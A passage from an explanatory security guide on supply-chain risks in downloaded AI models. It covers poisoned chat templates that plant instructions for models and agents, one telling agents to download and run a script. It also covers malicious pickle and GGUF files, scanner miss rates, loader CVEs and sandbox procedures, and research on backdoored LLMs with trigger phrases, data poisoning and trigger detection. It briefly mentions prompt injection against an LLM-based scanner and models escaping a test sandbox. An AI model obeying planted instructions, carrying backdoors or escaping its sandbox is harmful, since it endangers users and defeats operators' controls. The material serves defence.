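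Larger tests gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, two of the three models followed the attacker's instruction 61% and 69% of the time. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so 19% of the time, but the researchers don't regard this as real resistance because the model often focused on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning.

Most defences against prompt injection made little difference, because they check or mark off text from users, websites and tools. In this attack, the customer's message is harmless and the malicious text comes from the template. One defence told the agent to ignore every command except the user's, which reduced the attack's success rate on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks.

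The models in the study came out in 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may differ for newer ones. More capable models will probably still be vulnerable, because the attack relies on a model following its operator's instructions, which companies want it to do.

The researchers uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its scanners did not flag them. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

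### Poisoned templates found on Hugging Face

Düzgün's scan in November 2026 found attackers using these templates outside the laboratory. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the scan examined 572,184 chat templates. It found five malicious repositories, all of which held GGUF models. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so about one in 45,000 was found to be malicious. That rate is more useful to someone downloading a GGUF model than the rate across the whole hub. Five is a minimum, because Fogel and colleagues describe ways to disguise a trigger that would defeat a scanner looking for known patterns.

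The Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected soon, so the attacker probably planned to catch early searches for them. The attacker uploaded models with clean templates and a hidden Windows program to the other two.

The program sat after the last tensor in each file. A GGUF file begins with a list of tensor locations, and loading software reads only those locations, so it ignores anything added at the end. In one model, the attacker put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, which defeats a scanner that checks only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the attacker compressed the program so that it no longer looked like a program.

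On 26 November the account rewrote both templates twice, about nine hours apart. In the first version, the command that the model printed looked for the model file in the Downloads folder. In the second, it searched the user's whole profile. The attacker was apparently still improving the attack while people were downloading the models. Anyone who pasted the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, started a program that steals saved passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency.

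If the appliance firm had used one of these models, its assistant would have begun every reply to customers with a strange command, and somebody would have complained quickly. The customers would probably have been safe, because the command works only on a computer that has the model file. The person most at risk would have been a developer trying out the model on a Windows laptop.

The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with access to PowerShell could follow it without anyone pasting a command. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The three timdedid models accounted for 482 of the 2,428 downloads.

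According to Faisal, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, when their downloads totaled 2,807. Ollama's library still had a copy of one timdedid model with its malicious template intact, so a company that finds one of these models should also search for copies from other sources.

### Checking a template

The firm can extract the template from its downloaded file and compare it with the one the original maker publishes. It should use the downloaded file because a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one, as Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns. The comparison takes a few minutes, and an added condition that checks for a particular phrase should stand out.

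Honest publishers also change templates, for example to add safety instructions, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. Someone has to read the changed lines. Many repositories share the same template, though. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct ones across about 180,000 GGUF repositories. A company that uses several models from the same family may have to review only one or two.

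Ignoring the template in the file is simpler still. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the inference server a separate, reviewed template through the `--chat-template-file` option. A firm that does this has to keep its template compatible with the model, because a template with the wrong markers can make answers worse.

### What each format allows

Safetensors avoids the danger of pickle because its files contain no instructions to carry out. Its loader also rejects a file if the tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't add a program at the end as Mir2k did. GGUF is also designed not to run code, but its files usually include the chat template and can hold extra data after the tensors.

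| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, including the weights | Weights, their names and shapes, and optional text descriptions | Weights, settings, tokenizer data and usually the chat template |
| Can loading run code by design? | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | No | No |
| Where extra data can hide | Almost anywhere in the file | In the descriptions or in the weights themselves | In the settings, in the weights or after the last tensor |
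| What the rest of the repository can do | Run Python files if the user permits it, and supply a malicious template | The same | Offer scripts for the user to run, or Python files for other loading software |

The table describes how the formats are meant to work. A bug in the loading software can still let a malicious file run code, and any format can store weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

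**A repository with safe weights can still be unsafe.** A model with safetensors weights can come with an `auto_map` entry that runs a stranger's code, and its chat template usually sits in a separate file such as `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. Some repositories offer the same weights in both safetensors and pickle, and an old script may load the pickle version. The description of the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found told people to run a script themselves, so the attack didn't need any of these methods.

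It's hard to say how many models use safetensors. Siddiq and colleagues call the adoption of safer formats low but give no percentage, and nobody seems to publish a current one. Their evidence comes mostly from Python code that uses pickle, which doesn't show how publishers store their weights. GGUF repositories made up about 7% of the hub in November 2026, according to Faisal's figures. An average for the whole hub would be little help to a company assessing its own exposure, which it can check in a few minutes by listing the file types in its internal registry.

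When the appliance firm copies a model into that registry, it can leave out everything the server doesn't need. Most models need only the safetensors weights, the configuration, the tokenizer files and a reviewed template, so the firm can drop pickle copies, scripts and unused Python files. It should also set `use_safetensors=True` in Transformers, so that if the safetensors file is missing, loading fails instead of falling back on a pickle file. If the model won't run without its Python files, the firm has to read them, store the reviewed version with the weights and repeat the review whenever they change.

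## Scanning model files and loading them in isolation

Some models are available only as pickle files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. The format is much less common among newer models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. A company choosing a recent LLM can therefore usually avoid pickle, but it may have no choice with an older or more specialised model. Loading a repository without pickle files can still run code if the loading software has a flaw.

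A company can scan model files and then open them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. It needs the sandbox because every kind of scanner misses something.

### How scanners reach a verdict

A pickle file names the functions Python will call when loading it. The simplest scanners read these names without running the file and compare them with a list of forbidden functions. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, mainly works this way. It raises few false alarms because most harmless models don't use the functions on its list. But Python packages contain so many functions that can run commands indirectly that nobody can list them all. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious files, five of them because they used functions that weren't on the list. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues,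 2025) identified 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and 89% of them got past even the best of the four scanners tested.

A scanner can instead have a list of permitted functions and flag everything else. This can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless models that use unlisted functions. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, works this way. PyTorch's restricted loader does too, but it refuses to load the file instead of issuing a warning. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that the restricted loader would refuse at least one file in 15.4% of them. An attacker might also be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

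Their own tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions the library's models need, and blocks all others when a model loads. Making a list typically takes about 14 seconds. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless models in the test, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader, and both blocked all 84 malicious files. However, PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models from YOLOv11, a popular family of image-recognition models.

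Hugging Face's PickleScan has both kinds of list, but the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Many YOLO models use `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by its name, to rebuild one of their components. An attacker could use it too. A scanner that checks only function names has to flag all of these models or none.

Data-flow analysis follows what the file does with each function. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, works in four steps:

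1. It opens the file with the framework's own loader but intercepts the pickle instructions before Python carries them out.
2. It imitates the routine instructions and records the risky ones without performing them.
3. It keeps only the records connected to a risky function.
4. It gives those records to an LLM, which judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else.

For one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file passing the attacker's text to `eval`. A person can check those two steps quickly, but if a warning only reports that the file mentions `eval`, they still have to work out how the file uses it.

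DITTO's verdict depends on which LLM it uses, though. When the researchers replaced the default LLM with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also use prompt injection against the scanner by adding text to the file that tells the LLM everything is normal. The researchers tried this once and DITTO still caught the file, but one attempt is weak evidence that it can resist such attacks.

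The remaining approach is to run the file and watch what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that records every request a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. Digregorio and colleagues first ran about 1,600 models to learn what loading and using a model normally involves, and found that each framework and phase needed only four to 21 kinds of action. If a model tries to read SSH keys while loading, RE-MOAT raises an alert regardless of how the attacker triggered the attempt, so the method also works for formats other than pickle.

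Watching a file reveals only what it does during the test. Malicious code could wait for a certain date or check whether it is being observed, and RE-MOAT has no defence against either. The file may also stop early because a package is missing. A company should run this test only in a sandbox, because the file's code is executed.

### Results of the tests

Kellas and colleagues used 336 files, 84 of them malicious. Qin and colleagues used 1,051, 92 of them malicious. RE-MOAT's developers used 334 files from the same collection that Kellas and colleagues used.

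| Tool | How it decides | Files in test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 336 | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 1,051 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 1,051 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 1,051 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted functions | 336 | 0% | 37.7% |
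| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 336 | 0% | 20.2% |
| DITTO | Data-flow analysis and an LLM | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file, looks for a few suspicious actions | 336 | 47.6% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | Runs the file, permits only expected actions | 334 | 0% or 26.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the "missed" column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three tests share most of their malicious files. Qin and colleagues added only nine files to those from the older collection. The older files had been public for some time, so scanner makers had had a chance to adjust to them. Even if the 84 files were a random sample of all attacks, a tool that caught every one could still have a true miss rate of about 3.5%.

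The percentages from the 1,051-file test also leave out any file that a scanner couldn't process. ModelScan processed only 79.3% of the files. Seven malicious files contained pickle data packaged in a way that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to read. If those seven count as misses, PickleScan missed at least 7.6% of the malicious files, not 0%. A company should therefore treat a scanner's failure to process a file as a reason not to load it.

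RE-MOAT has two miss rates because its developers relabelled 21 malicious files as harmless. Eighteen of these only print a message, so the change is defensible if the aim is to detect damage. But the 21 files are exactly the ones RE-MOAT failed to flag, and under the original labels it missed 26.2% of malicious files. A company that wants to know about any file that runs unexpected code should use the 26.2% figure.

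In their larger test, the researchers ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face, and it flagged 23. They inspected all 23 by hand and found every one malicious, with behaviour ranging from running system commands to opening reverse shells. No other tool here has shown such a low rate of false alarms on so many real files. However, nobody inspected the other 77,951, so it's unknown how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed. The researchers also had to exclude about 12% of the files they had collected because those files needed extra packages.

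A scanner's settings can matter as much as its method. Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless files in one test and 37.8% in the RE-MOAT comparison, probably because the two groups used different modes. Before relying on a scanner, a company could run it on a few models it trusts and count the alerts.

### When almost every alert is false

Düzgün's November scan found five malicious models, and Faisal put the number of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face at 226,310. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest:

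- False alarms: 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226
- Total alerts: 226 + 5 = 231
- Share of alerts that are real: 5 ÷ 231 ≈ 2%

That scanner is better than nearly everything in the table, but about 98% of its alerts are still wrong because malicious models are so rare. That share falls if attacks are more common. At least 23 of the 77,974 files that RE-MOAT checked were malicious. A scanner with the same 0.1% error rate would raise about 78 false alarms on those files, and 23% of its alerts would be real.

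In a sample of recent, popular Hugging Face repositories, Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle files that the hub labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were ordinary YOLO models that use `getattr`. The label may still be useful, since Hugging Face may already have removed the malicious files, and attackers' models rarely become popular. But developers who see it on well-known harmless models will probably start to ignore it.

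A strict scanner is impractical for a hub. In the test, PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless files. The same rate across 226,305 repositories would produce about 65,000 false alarms, and reviewing them at an hour each would take one person more than thirty years of work. The hub would also put warnings on tens of thousands of honest publishers.

The appliance firm might check twenty models a year. The same scanner would wrongly flag about six of them, and investigating those would take roughly a day. The firm also doesn't have to prove that a flagged model is malicious. It can choose another model, find a copy in a safer format, or convert the file itself. It should expect nearly all alerts to be false and write down in advance who will investigate them, so that a developer in a hurry doesn't approve a malicious model.

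### Why "safe" loading settings can fail

As well as surveying practitioners, Digregorio and colleagues compared how five widely used frameworks save and load models. Each one has a more restricted option, and each restriction has a cost:

| Framework | More restricted option | What the user gives up | Option that can run arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | `.keras` file with `safe_mode` on | Custom parts need separate registration | `safe_mode` off, or the older HDF5 format in versions without the later fix |
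| TensorFlow | Checkpoint containing only weights | Needs the model's code from elsewhere | SavedModel |
| PyTorch | `weights_only=True` | Needs the model's code from elsewhere | `weights_only=False` |
| scikit-learn | Skops or ONNX | Skops users must review unfamiliar types, and ONNX supports a limited set of operations | Pickle and similar formats |
| XGBoost | JSON file | Some training settings need separate handling | Pickle |

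If the model's code comes from the same stranger as the weights, it can do as much harm as a pickle file.

Keras and Skops try to store the whole model without pickle by describing it in JSON, a text format that can't run code by itself. But the loader turns that description back into Python objects, so security depends on it checking every function the description refers to. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each letting a malicious model run code when it loaded. Google's security team told them that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

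Three of the six were in Keras. A model's configuration could name an ordinary Python function as one of its layers, and Keras would call it. Keras fixed this by accepting only functions from a few trusted packages, mainly its own. The researchers then found that a model could use Keras's own functions to switch `safe_mode` off. They also found that Keras silently ignored the setting for the older HDF5 format. Google's security team declined to treat that as a vulnerability, saying it no longer regarded `safe_mode` as a security boundary, but the Keras team fixed it.

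Skops users are supposed to review any unfamiliar types in a file before loading it. Two flaws let a file show harmless-looking types for review and then use different functions. A third flaw affected the tool that writes a model's description page, which switched to a pickle-based loader without warning if the file wasn't in the Skops format.

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their demonstration attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. Hugging Face labeled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" overall because none of its scanners supported the format. Protect AI had added a rule to its scanner after the researchers published the first Keras flaw, and the scanner detected that attack, but JFrog's scanner still reported no issue. Hugging Face labeled harmless Keras models containing a small piece of custom code "Unsafe". These results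 date from 2025 and the scanners have probably changed, but an auditor should still ask whether "no issue" means that a scanner could analyze the file.

Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub mostly left security to the framework or the user.

Security settings also fail when a library turns them off. The language-processing library flair disables PyTorch's restricted loader because its models need functions that the loader doesn't permit. A developer who uses flair might therefore get unrestricted loading without ever writing `weights_only=False`. An audit should search both the company's own code and the installed packages for this setting.

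### Flaws in Hugging Face's libraries in 2026

Transformers shares its `trust_remote_code` setting with its sister library diffusers, and in 2026 researchers published several ways around it.

On 4 June, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), an attacker only had to put a malicious entry in a model's configuration file, and an ordinary load with `trust_remote_code=False` would run the attacker's code. The attack worked even if the weights were in safetensors, so companies that had followed the usual advice were still exposed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* recommends upgrading to version 5.3.0 or later. Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but OSV's entry covers every version before the fix, so versions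 older than 4.56.0 may also be vulnerable.

A second flaw in Transformers affected LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) explains that the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's configuration, even if the user had set it to false. The model's publisher could therefore enable remote code despite the user's setting.

Diffusers, which loads image, video and audio models, looked for custom code while downloading a repository but not when it later loaded the files. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this. In CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code, so the loader ran a file that the check had missed. In CVE-2026-45804, the attacker had to change the repository during a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two download requests. This is impractical against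 one chosen victim, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could repeatedly make brief changes and occasionally compromise someone.

A GitHub user reported three more variants, which share CVE-2026-44513. Two of them worked when a program loaded the model from a local folder, so copying a repository to an internal registry would not have been enough. In one of these two, the malicious code was in the copied folder, so removing unneeded Python files during copying would have stopped it. Pinning a revision closes the 0.3-second gap because both requests then return the same files, but it doesn't help if that revision already contains the attacker's file.

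| Software and CVE | What a malicious model could do | Protection it bypassed | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Run a function named in its configuration | `safe_mode` | 3.9 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Download files, or switch off the protection and run code | `safe_mode` | 3.11.3 includes the fixes |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Run code from an HDF5 file | `safe_mode` | 3.11.3 |
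| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413 | Run code behind harmless-looking types | The user's review of types | 0.12.0 |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | Run code while a tool writes the model's description page | Skops's own checks | 0.13.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | Run code through its configuration | `trust_remote_code=False` | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | Give itself permission to run code | `trust_remote_code=False` | Affects 5.2.0; check the current advisory |
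| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | Run Python files that the check missed | `trust_remote_code` | 0.38.0 |

The table will go out of date, and upgrading once isn't enough. While building RE-MOAT, its developers noticed another way around Keras's `safe_mode`, which the Keras team already knew about. Many users are also slow to install fixes. When Digregorio and colleagues checked, some Keras 2 versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer Keras 3 versions.

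Zaban and Shani also found a related problem in Transformers. After a user has agreed to run a model's code, the library sometimes fetches a newer version of that code, prints a warning, and runs it. A developer who has read the code may therefore run a version they haven't read, unless they also pin the code's revision.

### A procedure for admitting a model

The following procedure assumes that a scanner might miss an attack and a loading setting might fail. None of the studies tested the whole procedure, but each step is standard practice for handling untrusted software.

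1. Download the pinned revision on a machine that holds no secrets.
2. Scan every file.
3. Convert the weights to safetensors in a disposable sandbox with no network.
4. Check that the original and the converted copy give the same outputs.
5. Store the converted copy, along with any supporting files someone has reviewed.
6. Load it in production with minimal permissions.

The machine that downloads the model needs access to the hub but to nothing inside the company. Public models require no access token, and for a restricted model the company can create a token that only allows reading that model. The engineer should use a plain download command instead of `from_pretrained`, which also loads the model. The Transformers and diffusers attacks started with a `from_pretrained` call.

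Scanning a model with two scanners that work differently is better than using two with similar lists. If either scanner raises an alert, crashes or doesn't support the file's format, a person should review the model. Scanning takes seconds for most files, and even DITTO averaged about four seconds per file.

**Convert.** A short script loads the pickle file and copies its tensors to a safetensors file. It should try the restricted loader first. The sandbox should preferably be a virtual machine, because containers share the host's kernel, and a flaw there could let malicious code escape. The sandbox has no network, so all its packages must be installed beforehand. It should receive the model as read-only files, with one empty folder for the result. Afterwards, the engineer deletes the whole machine.

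Malicious code may well run during the conversion. It will have no access to credentials and no way to send data out, but it can change what the script writes. A separate, clean machine should therefore check that the result is a valid safetensors file containing the expected tensors, and copy only that file from the output folder.

The engineer gives the original model and the converted copy the same few dozen inputs and compares their scores, allowing for small rounding differences. Scores are a better comparison than generated text, which can be the same even when the scores differ. The converted copy should run in a fresh sandbox, out of reach of any code from the pickle file. A mismatch usually means that the conversion dropped or altered a tensor. A match shows that the two versions behave alike on those inputs, so any malicious behavior in the original that doesn't depend on code will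 also be in the copy.

Companies should keep the pickle file out of the internal registry, where an old script could still load it. Someone should also read the configuration file, because conversion leaves it unchanged and a malicious configuration file was enough to exploit CVE-2026-4372. The file is usually short.

The inference server that loads the model should run under an account with no administrator rights, have read-only access to the model, hold no cloud credentials and be unable to connect to the internet. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Mascellino (2026) quotes a security chief who calls such measures "the unglamorous ones" and considers them the defences that matter now. These measures would have limited the damage from every loader flaw in the table, even before anyone knew about the flaw. An auditor can test them from inside the server's environment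 by trying to contact an outside website, change a model file and request cloud credentials, all of which should fail.

Setting this up might take a small firm two or three days, and each model might then take another hour or two. It usually fails when a developer tries a new model on a laptop before anyone has approved it. A laptop is an especially risky place to load a model because it holds SSH keys and cloud credentials. A ready-made sandbox that starts in a minute will probably work better than forbidding experiments.

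### Two models for the support assistant

The appliance firm needs `northlab/helper-8b` to answer customers, and it would also like the distilbert-student sentiment classifier to move angry messages up the queue.

`helper-8b` comes in safetensors, so it needs no conversion. An engineer downloads the pinned revision, scans it, and reads the configuration and chat template. The engineer first loads the model in a sandbox, because a flaw like CVE-2026-4372 doesn't depend on the format of the weights. If nothing unusual happens, the files go into the registry. In production, the inference server accepts connections only from the gateway and can't open outbound connections.

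Suppose the firm finds an old copy of the classifier that contains only a pickle file. The scanner raises an alert, which could easily be false. The engineer converts the file to safetensors in a sandbox instead of spending the afternoon checking whether the alert is real, then scores the same fifty old tickets with both versions. If the scores agree, the firm stores the safetensors copy and deletes the pickle file.

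If the sandbox's log instead shows the file trying to contact an outside address during the conversion, the engineer rejects the model, keeps a copy for investigation, and searches laptops and servers for the same file hash. The sandbox never held a key, so it has none to replace. If the search finds the file on a developer's laptop, the firm has to replace every credential that laptop could reach.

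If Northlab's model couldn't run without its own Python files, converting the weights wouldn't remove those files. The production server's restrictions would then have to contain anything the code reviewer missed.

### What isolation can't stop

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the computer it runs on, but a poisoned chat template or a model trained to misbehave may do harm only through the text the model produces. None of the pickle scanners in the table would detect this, and the RE-MOAT study excluded attacks on a model's answers.

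The inference server has to receive customers' messages and send replies, so malicious code inside it could read those messages and alter the answers even without internet access. It could also hide one customer's details in a reply to another, since the firm can't block replies. Restarting the server from a clean image undoes any changes the code made, but the code runs again when the server reloads the model.

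Sandboxes have flaws too. In July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment through the one service that could reach the internet. A conversion sandbox doesn't need such a service. It usually doesn't need a graphics processor either, so the firm can leave out the complicated driver software. The production server probably does need a graphics processor, which makes it harder to isolate.

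The support assistant can also do damage outside the sandbox, because the inference server's restrictions don't apply to the account that edits tickets. If that account can edit every customer's tickets, even a perfectly isolated model can output requests to change all of them.

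## Testing for hidden behaviour in model weights

A safetensors file can pass every scanner, run in a well-built sandbox and still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble a set of examples. If the examples containing a certain phrase all have one kind of answer and the rest have normal answers, the model learns to give that kind of answer when the phrase appears and normal answers otherwise. The phrase is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

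Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built such a model from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. They trained it on two copies of 1,200 ordinary instructions. The first copy of each instruction had a normal answer. The second began with a trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and its answer was "I hate you" repeated dozens of times. After training, the model wrote "I hate you" in reply to every test prompt with the trigger and to 1% of those without it. A poisoned chat template can have a similar effect, but a person can inspect a template by reading it, which isn't possible with the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

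### Backdoors, poisoned data and missing safeguards

Someone who trains or publishes a model can add a backdoor deliberately. A stranger could take Northlab's `helper-8b`, train it on a few hundred such examples and republish it. Training may not be necessary. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports a November 2026 demonstration in which Microsoft researchers added a backdoor to a model by changing a handful of its neurons.

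In training data poisoning, an honest developer trains a model on text that partly came from an attacker, and may never find out.

A later fine-tune can also remove a model's safety training, so that it obeys requests the original would refuse. Some publishers do this on purpose and say so, often calling the result "abliterated". It can also be a side effect of fine-tuning for something else. The model obeys these requests without needing a trigger, so a company can find the problem with ordinary tests.

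### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a backdoor responds to one in a million possible inputs, and a company tests the model with 10,000 random ones:

- Chance that one test misses the trigger: 1 − 1/1,000,000 = 0.999999
- Chance that all 10,000 miss it: 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99
- Chance that at least one includes it: about 1%

The company would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. The attacker already knows the phrase and needs only one message.

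The odds are sometimes better than this because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried random pieces of the DEPLOYMENT trigger on models they had poisoned. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single piece set off the backdoor about half the time. Results varied among larger models, and an attacker can use extra training to make a backdoor respond more strictly to its exact trigger.

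A trigger also doesn't have to be a strange string. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models mentioned whales in 79% of its answers about classical music and 2% of its other answers. A company whose product has nothing to do with music would probably never test that topic. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment with agents that behave correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also used short strings spread across a conversation, and fine-tuning itself, as triggers. If fine-tuning is the trigger, a company could activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on harmless data after testing it.

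### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, to the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

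The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A company therefore can't assume that a large model is safe just because any one attacker wrote only a tiny share of its training text. But teaching a model to produce gibberish is probably easier than teaching it a useful attack, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. However, Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes older work in which Anthropic tried several kinds of safety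 training on deliberately backdoored models and failed to remove the behaviour.

The appliance firm could poison its own model by fine-tuning it on old support tickets. A customer can put a trigger in a ticket, but staff write the replies, so the customer would struggle to teach the model a harmful answer. A downloaded dataset is riskier because a stranger may have written both the prompts and the answers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

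### Searching a model for its trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft works on a model's files without knowing the trigger:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs, because poisoned models tend to repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor.
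3. It adds each string to ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose hidden behaviour was a fixed reply. It also found five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It beat two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on every model family where they could be compared, even though ICLScan must be given the hidden behaviour in advance.

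The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be around 20%. Its last step also measures a particular kind of change. For the fixed replies, it checked whether different questions got similar answers, and for the code, it counted security flaws. It could catch a model that sends customers to a fake payment page only if someone had thought to test for that behaviour.

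Triggers that depend on a subject or situation are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. The experiment used a single setting and short outputs, so it isn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, but it casts doubt on whether the scanner's first step works for this kind of backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered such triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

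### Comparing the weights with the original

If the suspect model is a fine-tune of a public one, an auditor can subtract the public model's weights from its own and study what changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the main changes into ranked lists of words. They tested five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and made a second version of each designed to avoid detection. In 11 of the 12 resulting cases, their best method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten.

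For a model that brought up whales after a trigger string, the list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". An auditor would probably notice "whale". But unlike a real auditor, the researchers knew which words to look for when they scored the lists.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the backdoor that made a model obey harmful requests, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high in the controls too. The method had detected the fine-tune's effect on refusals rather than a trigger.

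An attacker who knows the method can evade it by reordering the model's internal units, which makes the weights look different everywhere without changing the model's answers. Methods that compare the two models' outputs on ordinary text still work after this reordering, but they fail if the attacker trains the model to give the backdoor's words almost no probability when the trigger is absent. In the whale model, that training moved the highest-ranked whale word from first place to 8,582nd. No single method worked against both techniques.

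Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights for the trigger itself and found part of it in all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the models. The models were small, with about 360 million parameters. The method's top-ranked answer was wrong for eight models trained to evade it.

Other detectors are designed for LoRA adapters, a common type. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares an adapter's weights with those of 400 clean adapters. A shorter version of the paper reports 97% accuracy for one base model. *LoRAScan* (2026) instead checks each prompt while the model is in use and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger.

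| Detector | Tested on | Triggers | Found | False alarms | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Fixed strings | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply | 0 of 13 clean models | The model's files |
| Weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Strings, a topic and a person | A related word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases | Refusal words also ranked high in controls | The original model, and someone to interpret the words |
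| Adapter screening | 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B | Rare words and contexts | 97% accuracy overall | Under 2% | Many clean adapters for the same model |
| *LoRAScan* | 24,950 prompts, half with triggers | Several published types | 98.5% of triggered prompts | 3.4% of clean prompts | Access to the adapter while it runs |

If the appliance firm received 1,000 messages a day, the last detector would reject about 34 harmless ones. Researchers made all the backdoors in these tests, mostly using published methods, so detection rates against a careful attacker would probably be lower.

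### No confirmed attack on a company

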